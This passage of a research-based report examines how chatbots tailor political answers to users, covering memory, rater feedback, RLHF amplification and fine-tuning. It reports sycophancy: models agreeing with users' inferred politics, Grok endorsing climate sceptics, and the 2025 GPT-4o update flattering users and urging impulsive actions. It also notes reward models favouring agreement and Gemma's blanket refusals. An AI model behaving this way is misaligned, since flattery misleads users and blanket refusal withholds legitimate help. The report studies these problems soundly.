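### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

As a control, some users talked about pineapple on pizza. Every system shifted its answers toward the user's taste, including Gemma, which had refused every direct question about abortion. The systems can therefore adapt to a user's opinions, and something in their training or instructions restrains them on politics.

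Most systems were consistent on the settled questions. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost identical answers that were in line with the science. Gemma never endorsed the sceptics' view, but took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to them, compared with at least 96% for other users. Grok's answers shifted more towards the sceptics' view, with an average score of 9.64 out of 10 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics endorsed their view outright. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user had defended it.

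In the abortion conversations, users also asked about gun control, which they had not previously mentioned. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion. This finding is shaky because it loses statistical significance when Claude is the only grader, and the two graders' scores agreed far less on guns than on any other topic.

### How Grok changed between releases

Timoneda ran the abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026 and tested Grok 4.3 five months later. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time, and even then mostly with liberals. The positions it took leaned toward the user's side, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers still leaned toward conservative users' side, averaging 0.83 with strong conservatives, but no longer toward liberal users' side. Its averages with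 strongly liberal users ranged from 3.9 to 4.7 over the three answers. It also took positions with conservatives more often than Grok 3 had.

With refusals scored at 5, the overall average changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72. A conventional bias score would not have shown most of the change. The direction of the change matches xAI leaders' public statements about making Grok less progressive, but the data don't show whether the company intended it. One grader scored both releases, and nobody can repeat the earlier test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

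### Stating a party or using its vocabulary

Timoneda's users revealed their politics through their opinions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel instead had the user state a party affiliation before each multiple-choice question. When the user stated no affiliation, six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user identified as a "conservative Republican" and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user identified as a "progressive Democrat".

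By one measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models had less room to move left because they already leaned that way. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest the shifts also differed because the models assume an anonymous questioner is a left-leaning academic. When asked which answer the anonymous questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a declared progressive.

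If that is right, part of the left lean in questionnaires is sycophancy toward a presumed tester. But a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also predict that the questioner wants to hear it. Introducing the user as an academic researcher barely changed the answers. This could be because the models were already answering as if to a researcher, or because the information had no effect on them.

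The announcement is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be a description of the user or an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. In the second case, the model would be following an instruction, so the experiment may overstate sycophancy.

Earlier research, reported by Fortune (2025), also found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed models' answers about the 2024 election to varying degrees.

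Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure this in seven open-weight and three closed models. It covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The questions come in pairs that have the same meaning but use the language of opposing sides, for example "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other.

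Changing the terms made the open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and the closed models in 4.2%. Both groups switched more often in multiple-choice answers (24.0% and 7.3%) than in free text (9.8% and 1.2%). Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched on 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on less than 1%.

Random variation probably explains only some of the reversals, because the answers moved systematically toward the side whose terms the question used. However, the terms are not perfect synonyms, and a difference in meaning may justify a different answer. The free-text rate for open-weight models also ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the grader. The test measures consistency across wordings, which matters for consistency across users because people on opposite sides tend to choose different words.

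Another part of POLI-SHIFT kept the questions the same but added a short biography of the user. Liberal and conservative biographies produced answers 0.83 to 1.48 points apart on a five-point scale for open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. A chatbot given only a user's age and education would therefore probably adjust its political answers far less than one given information about how the user votes.

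### What memory changed in real accounts

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the information about the user. CITP instead used the information ChatGPT already had about 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension used the participants' own accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

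Each account received each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two grader models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. The repeated answers made it possible to subtract random variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with memory on and off − average gap between answers in the same setting

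If two answers in the same setting typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6, memory's effect is 0.1 points.

That is close to the actual result of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. If slant scores follow a bell curve, this would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If memory moved a Democrat's and a Republican's answers equally far in opposite directions, the answers would end up about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

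The graders found an outright recommendation in only 2 of the 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about one time in four even if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since CITP found no substantial differences in their sources or tone.

Individual answers can change much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) without memory and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate (−3) with it. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that favoured the Democrats (−1.5) without memory and a neutral one with it. The Ohio answer became more balanced by moving toward the user's party, so the change would count as an improvement on a test that measures only bias.

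These results are preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change. They cover one product over four days. They could also understate personalization, because turning memory off does not hide everything about the user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying a similar question thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

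### Why tests through an API miss this

API tests leave out personalization, so the model has no information about who is asking. These tests can detect inconsistency between users only if the tester writes an identity into the prompt. Timoneda did this for GPT, Claude and Grok, so the experiment is good evidence of how these models respond when given a user's political views. It cannot show how often the consumer products have this information, or whether their system prompts would change the response.

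A model's answers can also depend on whether people use it through the API or the chat interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with two ChatGPT models, half through each route, with another model playing a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 differed less, and its behaviour was worse in the chat interface. OpenAI had said it provided these API versions so that researchers could evaluate the chat models.

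The study did not cover politics, but it suggests that researchers can't correct API results with a simple adjustment, because the error can be in either direction. Kirgis and colleagues used new accounts and temporary chats, so stored memories are an unlikely cause of the differences. They also found that the behaviour of one API version reversed within two months.

Studies of other subjects have found similar gaps. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, ChatGPT's interface and API shared no source websites in 60.9% of matched answers. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which covers health advice, recommends that regulators require developers to give researchers API access to the systems consumers use. For political answers, that access would need to include realistic memories. Otherwise researchers would still have to recruit users and work inside their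 accounts, as CITP did.

### A partisan direction inside one model

A model can adapt to a user's party only if it represents partisanship internally. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found such a representation in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model has 32 layers, each of which represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a simple classifier on each layer's numbers to predict the author's party.

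At layer 18, the classifier found a direction, ŵ, that separated the parties well. A tweet's partisan score is its position along that direction:

z = h · ŵ

In random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the Republican tweet scored higher 94.5% of the time. When Tam instead asked the model to name each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the model contains partisan information that its answers don't always reflect.

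Tam then changed this component while the model was writing. Replacing h with h − (h · ŵ)ŵ removes the component, and strengthening it pushes the text toward one party. Given the opening "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model wrote that 41 million workers would benefit when pushed left, and that the raise would cost $1,200 per family when pushed right. It attributed each figure to a think tank on the matching side. In other examples, it attributed statements to real politicians, but Tam could not trace the statements to them.

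This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. Tam also treats it as part of how models represent their users, but the experiment involved no users, only politicians' tweets and direct changes to the model. The effects were uneven. The model still opposed repealing Obamacare when pushed to the right, and some answers kept a clear slant after the partisan component was removed. A stronger test would check whether a user's remarks move the model along this direction, and whether blocking that movement makes answers to different users more alike.

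### How much the differences could matter

A slanted answer matters most if it changes what people believe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this happens with 3,160 registered voters who used a custom chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

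After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert version had little effect, partly because the subject rarely came up and partly because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic discussion. Even for people who did receive the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

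These figures cannot be compared directly with CITP's 0.10, which measures the slant of answers, not people's opinions. Still, ChatGPT's memory only slightly changed the emphasis of its answers, while the experimental chatbot had instructions to persuade. Memory alone would therefore probably change a typical user's opinions very little.

There are two reasons for caution. People who ask a chatbot about an election chose the subject themselves, so they may pay more attention than someone who comes across a remark about basic income. Also, Velez and colleagues tested arguments against users' opinions, whereas memory moved answers toward those opinions. Reinforcement might make people more certain, or less willing to consider the other side, without changing which side they support. Because it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, its effects on an election result would tend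 to cancel out, but the parties' supporters would move further apart.

### Should everyone get the same answer?

Even if tailored answers persuade few people, there may be other reasons to object to them. The argument for giving everyone the same answer can be set out as follows:

1. The evidence and the main arguments on a political question are the same whoever asks.
2. People who ask a chatbot about politics want to understand the question, not hear their own opinions repeated.
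3. Users can't see the answers that other people get, so they can't notice tailoring or correct for it.
4. People need some shared information to argue productively about politics, and many of them now use the same few chatbots.
5. Chatbots should therefore give everyone the same substantive answer.

The first premise is strongest for factual questions. Human activity warms the climate whether or not the user believes it, so Grok's concessions to sceptics are errors. The premise is weaker for advice, because a useful answer can depend on the user's priorities, as when a user says "I care most about my cost of living" and asks whom to vote for. Two users with different priorities can reasonably get different answers, but they have also asked different questions. The premise still rules out different answers for a Democrat and a Republican who state the same priority.

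The second premise is true of many users but not all. Some want the best case for their own side and can ask for it, so the premise supports a default that users can override, not a ban on one-sided help. It also doesn't rule out tailoring explanations to the listener. A farmer who doubts climate change may learn more from rainfall records than from a graph of global temperatures. Supporters of tailoring can fairly say that showing two people different evidence may be the best way to bring them to the same accurate conclusion.

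The third premise is the hardest to answer. People who choose a conservative or progressive newspaper know what they are getting and can buy another one. Chatbot users may not realise that a system has inferred things about them, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns. Timoneda adds that the differences exist only across conversations, so no user can find them by reading a single answer. A notice that memory influenced an answer would help, but it would not show what had changed. A button that regenerated the answer without memory would be more informative, although some of the difference would come from random variation.

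The fourth premise is less certain. People already get political information from different newspapers, friends and websites, so modest differences between chatbot answers may add little to this variety. The case for consistency also depends on the quality of the shared answer. If a popular chatbot has a slant, perfect consistency exposes every user to it, and opposing slants in different answers no longer cancel out.

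Developers also have practical reasons not to give every user the same answer. According to Timoneda, critics can quote a direct answer as the company's own position, an answer that agrees with the user looks manipulative once people compare responses, and a refusal is unhelpful. When users asked Gemma directly about abortion, it treated them all alike only by refusing every time. Refusing may be acceptable for a moral question, but it would be a poor response to a question about what a law says.

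A chatbot can adapt its answers to a user's location, level of knowledge and stated priorities, but its facts, its conclusions on settled questions and the main arguments it includes should not depend on the user's inferred politics. If asked about the minimum wage, it could begin with labour costs for a café owner and with rent for a warehouse worker. Both answers should contain the same estimates of job losses and the same main arguments, and neither should change if the chatbot learns how the user votes.

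## How feedback from many users changes a model

Ratings from users can change the answers that a later model gives to everyone, whereas a chatbot's memory affects only the answers it gives to one person. How much the later model's answers change depends on whose ratings the developer collects and how strongly it trains the model to produce highly rated answers.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed weight

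A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

Each comparison adjusts the reward model's weights to make the person's choice more probable under the formula. Unexpected votes have more effect, so a vote for A pushes the gap five times as hard when the predicted chance of A was 50% as when it was 90%. The pushes from votes for A and votes for B balance once the prediction matches the actual share of votes. If 90% of votes go to A, the gap settles at ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

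Suppose answer A supports a higher minimum wage, answer B opposes it, every Democrat prefers A, and every Republican prefers B. With an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If the developer replaces half of that feedback with ratings from an evenly split population, A gets 70% of the votes and the gap falls to ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If all the feedback comes from the evenly split population (full pooling), the gap is 0.

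The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal version of this step (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The probability of answer y after training is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

π₀(y) is the probability of y before training, β is the strength of the training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table is for a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give A or B.

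| Source of the feedback | Votes for A | Reward gap | Chance of A if β = 1 | Chance of A if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Democrats, 10% Republicans | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% |
| Half from an evenly split population | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% |
| All from an evenly split population | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

At β = 1, the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to its share of the raters' votes. With stronger training, it gives the majority's answer more often than the majority's share of the votes, so even modest imbalances among raters can matter.

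Developers can train a reward model to predict whether users will give an answer a thumbs-up, even though a thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat product whose users could give answers a "love" reaction. The researchers used a reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions when users tried each version. Ratings are therefore predictable enough to train on, though the score does not measure whether the answers people love are accurate or fair.

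### What pooling hides

In the example, the reward gap is 0 because everyone has a firm preference and these preferences cancel out, not because people are indifferent.

Suppose a third answer, C, sets out both cases and is everyone's second choice. Republicans prefer C to A, and Democrats prefer C to B, so each comparison splits evenly and all three answers get the same score. Training on the pooled votes would not favour C over either partisan answer, even though C is the only one that nobody ranks last. The votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

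The result also depends on who is in the pool. If 60% of the raters were Democrats, the gap would be 0.41 instead of 0. An evenly split pool of Americans might look lopsided to users in other countries, so a developer that pools ratings still has to decide whose opinions to include.

Pooling feedback from many users doesn't prevent sycophancy. If users' questions reveal their politics, the reward model can learn to score answer A higher for Democrats and answer B higher for Republicans. Averaged across the two groups, the answers score the same, but a chatbot trained on those scores learns to agree with whoever is asking.

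### How models learn to agree

Users were changing chatbots' behaviour long before current training methods existed. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some of these messages repeated what a user had told it to say. User ratings change a chatbot's answers more slowly, because they are first used to train a reward model, which is then used to retrain the chatbot. This delay gives developers time to filter the feedback.

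Research on sycophancy began by studying how a user's stated views influence a model's answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that when users introduced themselves with a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy, models trained on human feedback tended to give multiple-choice answers that matched it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in ordinary written answers from five assistants of the time, then looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected.

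A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the answer that agreed scored higher 45% of the time. Some sycophancy was present before training with this reward model began, so ratings were not its only source.

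Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on ratings makes sycophancy worse. With light training, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, this depends on the average of the log-odds, not on how many comparisons the agreeing answer wins. Suppose that in nine pairs of answers, 60% of people prefer the one that agrees, and in a tenth pair only 1% do. The average is

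[9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + ln(0.01/0.99)] / 10 ≈ −0.09

The average is negative, so training would slightly discourage agreement, even though most people preferred it in nine pairs out of ten. Strong objections to a few very bad answers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on these questions and more truthful on the others.

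The raters may share the user's mistaken belief, or they may prefer a supportive tone. If shared beliefs are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions than when independent raters do, though they have not tested this. Such an effect would be a particular problem for thumbs-up buttons, because the person who clicks is normally the one who asked.

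Newer evidence suggests that the bias toward agreement is weaker than the early studies implied, but not on every subject. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human ratings. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

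| Ratings | All claims | Contested factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer) | +10.6 points | +9.8 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (users comparing models) | +8.6 | +7.8 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +1.1 | +3.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Agreeing is also often right, for example when the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

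The last column matters most for politics because disputes over issues such as abortion are largely moral. In Chatbot Arena, the bias toward agreement on contested moral claims was more than twice the overall figure. Some of this may be a dislike of evasion, since an evasive answer would count as less agreeable than an endorsement. Still, raters seem more likely to reward a chatbot for taking their side on moral questions than the overall averages suggest.

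### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

The clearest example from a deployed system is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025. It combined several changes, including to how the company used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

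An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w) × main score + w × rating score

Suppose an accurate but unwelcome answer has a main score of 0.8 and a rating score of 0.5, while a flattering answer has a main score of 0.6 and a rating score of 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the accurate answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

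OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision wrong.

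The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault, because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the new reward and one of the measures of success. A model trained to earn them should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. A developer that used predicted love reactions to approve releases would have the same problem.

OpenAI reversed the GPT‑4o update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also decided to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good.

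The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode does not prove that ratings alone caused the change. The episode also concerned agreeableness in general, and OpenAI did not report a test of political answers in either of its statements. A more agreeable model would probably endorse more of its users' political opinions, whether left or right.

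### Who gives ratings and what they rate

Companies publish little about the people who rate their models' answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Over three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. The sample came partly from online forums for AI enthusiasts and does not represent ChatGPT's users, especially today's. But the survey also found that daily users were more likely to rate answers, which suggests that frequent users have a disproportionate influence on the model.

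Most respondents (76%) had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but only 29% had written comments. Commenters mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how ChatGPT worked for their purposes or report technical problems. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the motives listed. If people give thumbs ratings for similar reasons, most of those ratings have little to do with political slant.

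A rating on a political answer is also hard to interpret. A user might give a thumbs-down to an answer about the minimum wage because a figure was out of date, because the answer was too long or because they disagreed with it. If few people rate answers on a subject, each rating has more influence. Research has found that a small number of raters can affect a model's answers for all users.

Feedback from public comparison sites is also unbalanced. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. About 717,000 of the votes were on English prompts, 133,000 on Chinese and 114,000 on Russian. Voters also became harder to please. On English prompts, the share who judged both answers bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, so old and new ratings do not mean quite the same thing.

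Party differences in the overall audience look modest compared with the 90/10 example. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in an American workforce survey used AI frequently at work in early 2026, a difference that education largely explains. If the parties were the same size and users rated answers at the same rate, 55% of the partisan ratings would come from Democrats. Even if everyone rated answers along party lines, the reward gap would be only 0.19. But individual chatbots can still have very unbalanced audiences when the overall market is balanced.

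### Two copies of one model, two audiences

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback from different audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans.

The training used the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most in OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues built. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each picking one of the survey's options, and fifty simulated users compared them. Simulated Democrats always preferred an answer with the option most popular among real Democrats to one with the least popular option, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. The researchers trained each copy directly on these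 choices, without a separate reward model.

They then asked both copies 160 new questions. To check whether any differences followed party lines, they gave each chosen option a a margin:

m(a) = share of Democrats who chose a − share of Republicans who chose a

If one copy picks an option that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose, that copy's margin is 0.4. The directional gap is the average difference between the two copies' margins.

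On average over five complete runs, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the new questions, those of GPT-OSS-20B to 20.6% and those of Mistral-7B to 12.1%. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average, which would happen by chance one time in 32 for each model family. Gentler training reduced the differences to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, so the developer's training settings mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

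Feedback on some subjects also affected answers on others. The researchers removed one of four subject areas, such as economic policy and welfare, from training and then tested the models only on that area. Qwen's copies still differed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept at least about two thirds of their directional gap. The effect was less reliable in the other two families. Mistral's copies showed a stable party difference mainly on economic questions, and GPT-OSS's differences did not consistently follow party lines. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so its results mean little on their own.

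### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to vary the amount of feedback. With 10, 20 and 50 simulated users per question, the two copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of new questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding users with the same opinions provides more training toward the same target, a gap of 2.2 whether there are ten users or ten million. The effect of adding users should therefore eventually level off as the language model approaches that target.

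This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run. In the separate pooling experiment, the same settings with 20 users gave 31.9% instead of 26.9%. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of 5 points, which is nearly as large as each step in the volume experiment.

Pooling had a much clearer effect. The researchers replaced more and more of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

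| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also shows how much two copies can differ by chance, which the main experiment could not measure because it did not train two copies on the same audience. At full pooling, both copies learned from the same population and still disagreed on 3.8% of questions. If chance has a similar effect on the larger models, it explains only part of their differences.

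Pooling can leave room for sycophancy, as the earlier example of questions that reveal a user's politics suggests. In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on balanced feedback that labelled every user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then answered the two parties differently on 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen on only 3% to 4%. The order was reversed in the main experiment, where Qwen's copies moved furthest apart. The reversal may be a coincidence, since there was only one run per model. Still, a model that stays near the centre overall could be adapting its answers to users' politics, as Timoneda observed in deployed systems.

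### How far real audiences might push

Törnberg and colleagues designed the experiment to make an effect visible, not to estimate its size in real products. The models are small, the feedback is synthetic, and all the answers are multiple-choice. The design also exaggerates the pressure on the models, particularly by using 90/10 audiences and assuming that all members of a party reward the same answer.

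The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much these two assumptions matter. In a companion experiment, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose a given AI system differed by at most 19.9 percentage points. If the parties are the same size, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose a chatbot, its audience is split 60/40. People also disagree within parties, so the last column of the table assumes that only 60% of each party's members prefer that party's usual answer.

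| Audience | Gap if everyone follows the party line | Gap if 60% of each party does |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

With more realistic assumptions, the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.08. Strong training could amplify even a small gap, but real developers also use other reward signals, which may move the model in a different direction. The most popular chatbots have many users in both parties, so each company already pools feedback from both to some extent.

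There is little sign so far that deployed chatbots' politics are shifting with those of their users. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Grok's change is weak evidence that user feedback had an effect, because xAI's leaders had openly said they wanted it to be less progressive.

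### Whether the drift can feed on itself

Törnberg and colleagues worry about a longer process they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. In this spiral, people choose chatbots that suit their politics, each chatbot learns from its own users, and the growing differences between chatbots lead users to divide further by politics. This can happen only if political identity influences which chatbot people choose, feedback moves the models apart, and users respond to the resulting differences.

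There is good evidence that people's politics influence which AI system they choose. In the companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. They were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. *@Grok Is This True?* found a similar pattern in almost 1.7 million fact-checking requests on the social network X in 2025. Requests to Grok came disproportionately from Republicans, while requests to its rival Perplexity came disproportionately from Democrats.

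Only the experiments described above, which used small models and simulated raters, have shown that feedback can make models diverge. To test this directly, a company would have to train copies of a production model on ratings from different groups of its own users.

The least certain part is whether users would respond to the differences. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had Americans check political headlines with left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots. The chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines even when a chatbot's slant differed from the user's politics. But the slant was easy to see, because the chatbots were told to reflect an ideology, searched different news outlets and marked their sources in blue or red. Differences that come from ratings would be much harder to notice.

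People may also respond to a brand more than to its answers. In the study of X, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but knowing Perplexity's name had no such effect. Reputation could keep audiences divided between chatbots even if the chatbots' answers were similar. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blinded experiment in which people choose between the two trained copies without seeing their names, which would distinguish the effect of the brand from that of the answers.

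To see what would happen if all three parts worked together, they built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 and +1, with one cluster around −0.4 and another around +0.4. The models start close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, users choose a model, usually one near their own position, and the model's position z then changes to

z + η(f − z) − λz

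Here f is the average feedback from the model's users, η is how fast the model adapts to them, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to the centre.

In the standard version, small initial differences grew, and models that began slightly to the left or right of the others generally stayed on that side. The divergence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback between models or gave every model the pooled average. However, the pooled average is a poor match for most people, since it lies near 0 and only about 9% of the simulated users are within 0.1 of that point.

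The outcome depends heavily on α, which measures how strongly users respond to political fit. While the models are still close together, the simulation's equations imply that differences grow only if

0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

where 0.41 is the average distance of users from the centre. With the standard settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), α must exceed about 2.9. The standard simulation uses 4. From the companion experiment, Törnberg and colleagues derive four possible values, 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03, depending on which task they use and how large a difference they assume users perceive. Only the highest would start the spiral under these settings, although users' habit of returning to the same model could tip a borderline case. In the experiment, 71% chose a model they had preferred before.

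A company could stop its own models from drifting apart by pooling ratings, but it has no access to other companies' ratings. If Republicans mostly rate Grok and Democrats mostly rate Claude, neither company gets a balanced sample. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, which would not require companies to exchange users' raw ratings. A company could also reweight its own feedback so that each party counts equally, but it would first have to know or infer how its users vote.

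## How fine-tuning shifts political answers by accident

A developer can change a model's political answers without collecting user ratings. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as taxes or hiring, can also change what the model writes about crime or the environment. To judge how much fine-tuning adds to a model's political lean, researchers need to know how strong that lean was beforehand.

### Political content in the training data

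Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled training documents from three open models and used two language models to label each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

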